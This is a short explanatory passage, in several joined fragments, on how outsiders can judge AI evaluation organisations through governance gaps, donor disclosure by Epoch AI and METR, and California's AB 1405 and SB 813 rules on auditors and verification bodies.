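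One warning sign is rarely enough to reject an evaluator. Luthien left its mission director's seat empty when it became a PBC in early 2026, which may have been reasonable for a company with two founders. It would be more worrying if the seat were still empty after three years and two rounds of investment.

Published donor lists differ in detail. Epoch AI gives the date and amount of each donation of $70,000 or more, so a reader can see which donors matter most. METR names more than a dozen supporters on its "About" page but gives no amounts there, so an outsider would have to ask how much losing one of them would hurt METR.

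California's AB 1405, as summarised by CalMatters, will provide some further checks. Registered auditors will have to show their registration number on advertisements for covered audits, and the public will be able to report misconduct through the state's registry. Auditors may not stop employees from reporting wrongdoing or punish them for it, so outsiders can also look for employment contracts that try to silence staff.

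If the state designates Fernhill as an IVO, an outsider can also read its annual report to the state. If Fernhill redacts the report, it must keep the full version for five years. SB 813 requires the state to consider conflicts of interest, false statements in applications or audit reports, poor record-keeping and lapses in cybersecurity when it writes its procedures for suspending or ending a designation. An outsider can ask Fernhill about all of these before the state does.
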